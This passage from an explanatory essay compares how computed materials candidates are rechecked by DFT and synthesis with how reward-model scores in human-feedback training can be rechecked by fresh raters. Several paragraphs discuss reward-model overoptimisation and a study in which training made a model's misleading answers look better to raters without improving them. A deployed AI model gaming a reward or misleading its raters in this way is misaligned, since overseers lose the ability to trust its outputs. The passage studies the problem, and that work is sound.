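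A search can also lead to structures that don't make physical sense. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) found unphysical low-energy structures for every learned potential it tested. *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization* (2025) searched for the most stable silver sulfide clusters with three general-purpose potentials. In more than half the cases, the most stable structure under the potential differed significantly from the most stable one under DFT.

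Newer potentials can do much better. In *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ran evolutionary searches of about 10,000 structures each with 12 of them, and rechecked the lowest-energy structures with DFT. The potentials ranged from nearly as good as DFT to almost useless. The best reproduced their reference functional with errors smaller than the differences between functionals, and most of the successful ones ranked the correct structure first.

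A recheck does not always remove many candidates. In *When optimized geometries are not optimal*, Majumdar, Samynathan and Ramakrishnan (2026) studied molecules that might be useful in displays because the usual energy order of two of their excited states is reversed. On 13 difficult molecules, geometries from two common methods could make the order look reversed when it was not. But when they recalculated three larger sets with better geometries, the number of promising molecules hardly changed. It rose from 30 to 32 in one set, stayed at 46 in another and fell from 8 to 7 in the third. Most of the earlier studies had already used fairly good geometries. The molecules that qualify can also change even when the totals are similar.

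### From the computer to the furnace

A laboratory test can reveal errors that all the computed levels share. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) started with 4.4 million computed crystals. They used a learned score to estimate which ones a chemist could make, and narrowed the list to 80 with further filters and expert judgement. They tried to make 24 of these in three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. Of the other 16, seven matched the intended structure, two were different forms of the intended compound, and seven failed.

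The success rate was therefore 44% of the samples analysed, or 29% of all attempts. Several of the successes were not new, because the database had wrongly listed known materials as theoretical. In one of the seven, the intended structure made up only 3.3% of the sample.

An earlier version of the score shows how selection picks out the candidates a model overrates. It was based only on a crystal's composition, and the team failed to make any of the nine materials chosen with it. Most were implausible forms of well-known compounds. A version based only on structure avoided these but favoured unrealistic chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇. A combined score did better, presumably because few implausible candidates scored well on both composition and structure.

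### What a recheck costs and what it can settle

For materials, rechecking takes little work compared with the search. Marcial and colleagues needed DFT calculations for only a small share of the structures their searches visited, and the 24 syntheses took three days. A coupled-cluster recheck of a large crystal would be much harder.

In human feedback, rechecking with ordinary raters is also cheap. If people prefer a trained model's answers to the old ones 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 cents each, they would cost about $400. Mapping a whole curve takes far more comparisons, which is why Gao and colleagues used a gold model. Kim and colleagues needed over 500,000 model runs to measure the overoptimisation of a single reward model, which was possible only because a program can check a mathematical answer.

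Rechecking the winner removes the error that inflated its score only if the new judge's errors are independent of the old one's. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the winner has a score of 3.55 and a true quality of 1.77. A second, independent measurement would average 1.77. But if half of the error variance comes from a habit that all raters share and the reward model has learned, new raters would give the winner an average of 2.66. The developer would notice that the first score was too high, but half of the overestimate would remain.

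Wen and colleagues' disputed study of misleading answers illustrates the risk. Training hardly improved the outputs, but anyone with only fresh ratings and no answer key would have had reason to think it did.

DFT and SCAN can share errors too, but chemists can also check predictions by experiment. If a laboratory makes a predicted crystal and its X-ray pattern matches, that confirms the prediction that the crystal can be made. A failed synthesis is weaker evidence, because a different temperature or starting material might have worked. For human feedback, experts or an answer key can settle whether a program runs or a citation exists. A panel that reflects for a week could show whether its members still approve of a high-scoring answer, but not whether other people would after reflecting on it.

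Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh ratings as the language model changes. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing a run into k stages with new labels before each one raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same at every stage. New labels reduce the error that comes from unfamiliar answers, but not the error that comes from habits all raters share.

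Rechecking winners cannot recover good candidates that the first score rejected. PBE places the known form of barium iodide, BaI₂, 9 meV per atom above the hull, so a search with a 1 meV limit would have discarded it. SCAN correctly ranks it as the most stable form. Chemists can reduce this risk by rechecking everything within a wider margin. Developers can also send raters a random sample of low-scoring answers to see how often the reward model rejects answers people would have preferred.
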